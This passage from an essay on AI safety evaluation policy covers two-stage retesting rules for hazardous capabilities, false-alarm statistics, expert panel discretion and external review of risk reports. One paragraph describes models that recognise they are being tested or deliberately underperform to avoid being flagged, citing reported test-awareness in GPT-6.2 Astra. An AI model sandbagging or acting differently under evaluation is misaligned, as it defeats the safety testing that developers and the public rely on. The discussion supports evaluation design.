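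The developer can instead require two clean repeats after an alarm, the rule suggested earlier for chance failures. A hazardous model then gets through 4.8% of the time, back under the 5% limit. The rule also helps harmless models. If a model has a 10% success rate on all 20 exercises and the results are independent, it passes every first test only 50% of the time. If it can clear each alarm with two clean repeats, it earns the certificate 96% of the time.

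Testing will neither confirm nor rule out some hazards. The developer then has to weigh the burden of keeping the precautions against the harm from a missed hazard, and should say publicly that it has not ruled the hazard out. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra did this, and Anthropic's statements about Mythos 5 were also fairly open about how uncertain its judgement was.

### Objections to the design

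Confirmed false alarms are more likely when a screening test and its retest share errors. If their scores for a harmless capability have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are positive rises from 0.25% to 1.2%, and the chance of any confirmed false alarm among 20 otherwise independent hazards rises from 4.9% to about 22%. Errors shared across hazards don't raise the overall chance above 5% if the chance for each hazard stays at 0.25%, because Bonferroni's limit (20 × 0.25%) holds under any correlation between hazards.

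Fresh tasks remove some of this correlation between the screening test and the retest. OpenAI's tests of Astra included software flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's April 30 knowledge cut-off, so it could not have learned the answers in training. The developer should also change the grader and, if possible, the testing team. These changes don't help if the model recognises both times that it is being tested. A model that deliberately underperforms could avoid being flagged at the screening stage and so never be retested. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it did for GPT-6 Astra.

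Judgement cannot be reduced to a significance level. Anthropic made a good version of this argument in 2024, when it abandoned fixed tests because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold of concern, and because the best tests change often. The pace of AI research is even harder to capture with a significance test, because there is only one history of progress and no control group.

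Under this design, experts still choose the hazards, limits and tasks, but they have less room for judgement once the results are in. They should be free to raise an alarm without a significant result, as OpenAI did when it combined early scores with expert opinion. They should have less freedom to cancel one, because a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to find a registered test unconvincing. A panel that wants to set aside a positive result should publish the result, its reasons and its estimate of the probability that the hazard is present.

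A developer could also test its expert panel by giving it the records of several unnamed models, including one known to have the capability and one known to lack it, and reporting how often the panel judges them correctly. The panel's error rate matters most for the newest capabilities, but there may be no model known to have them, so the error rate for those capabilities would remain uncertain.

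*Trials are expensive and slow.* The two-stage design answers this objection fairly well for automated tests, since a harmless model needs only about 5% more data than it would without retests. The objection is stronger for trials with people. The laboratory study by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, and a developer can't run a study like that for each of 20 hazards before every release.

A developer could screen with cheap computer-based tests and keep laboratory trials for the retest. But a cheap test often measures an easier skill, and AI already raises novices' scores on such tests far more than it has raised their success in the laboratory. A cheap screen may therefore raise alarms far more than 5% of the time, and each alarm would lead to precautions that last until the laboratory trial ends. Anthropic already has safeguards against known biological weapons, so keeping them on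 during a long trial would add little burden, much less than holding back a model that defenders need.

Developers evaluate their own models, and a developer that controls the tasks, the runs and the report can influence the result at every stage, whatever the alpha. If an outside body holds the registered plan and the fresh tasks, the developer has fewer ways to arrange a clean retest.

Some evidence suggests that outside review reveals information that would otherwise stay hidden. METR read Anthropic's unredacted risk report, said that the public version understated the acceleration, and gave readers the figure of 1.97. However, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argues that publishing the details would help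 competitors go faster.

Anthropic's policy now requires a full external review when a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, they see almost everything, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic selects them, with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company. The policy gives them no power to stop a release, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the risk report.
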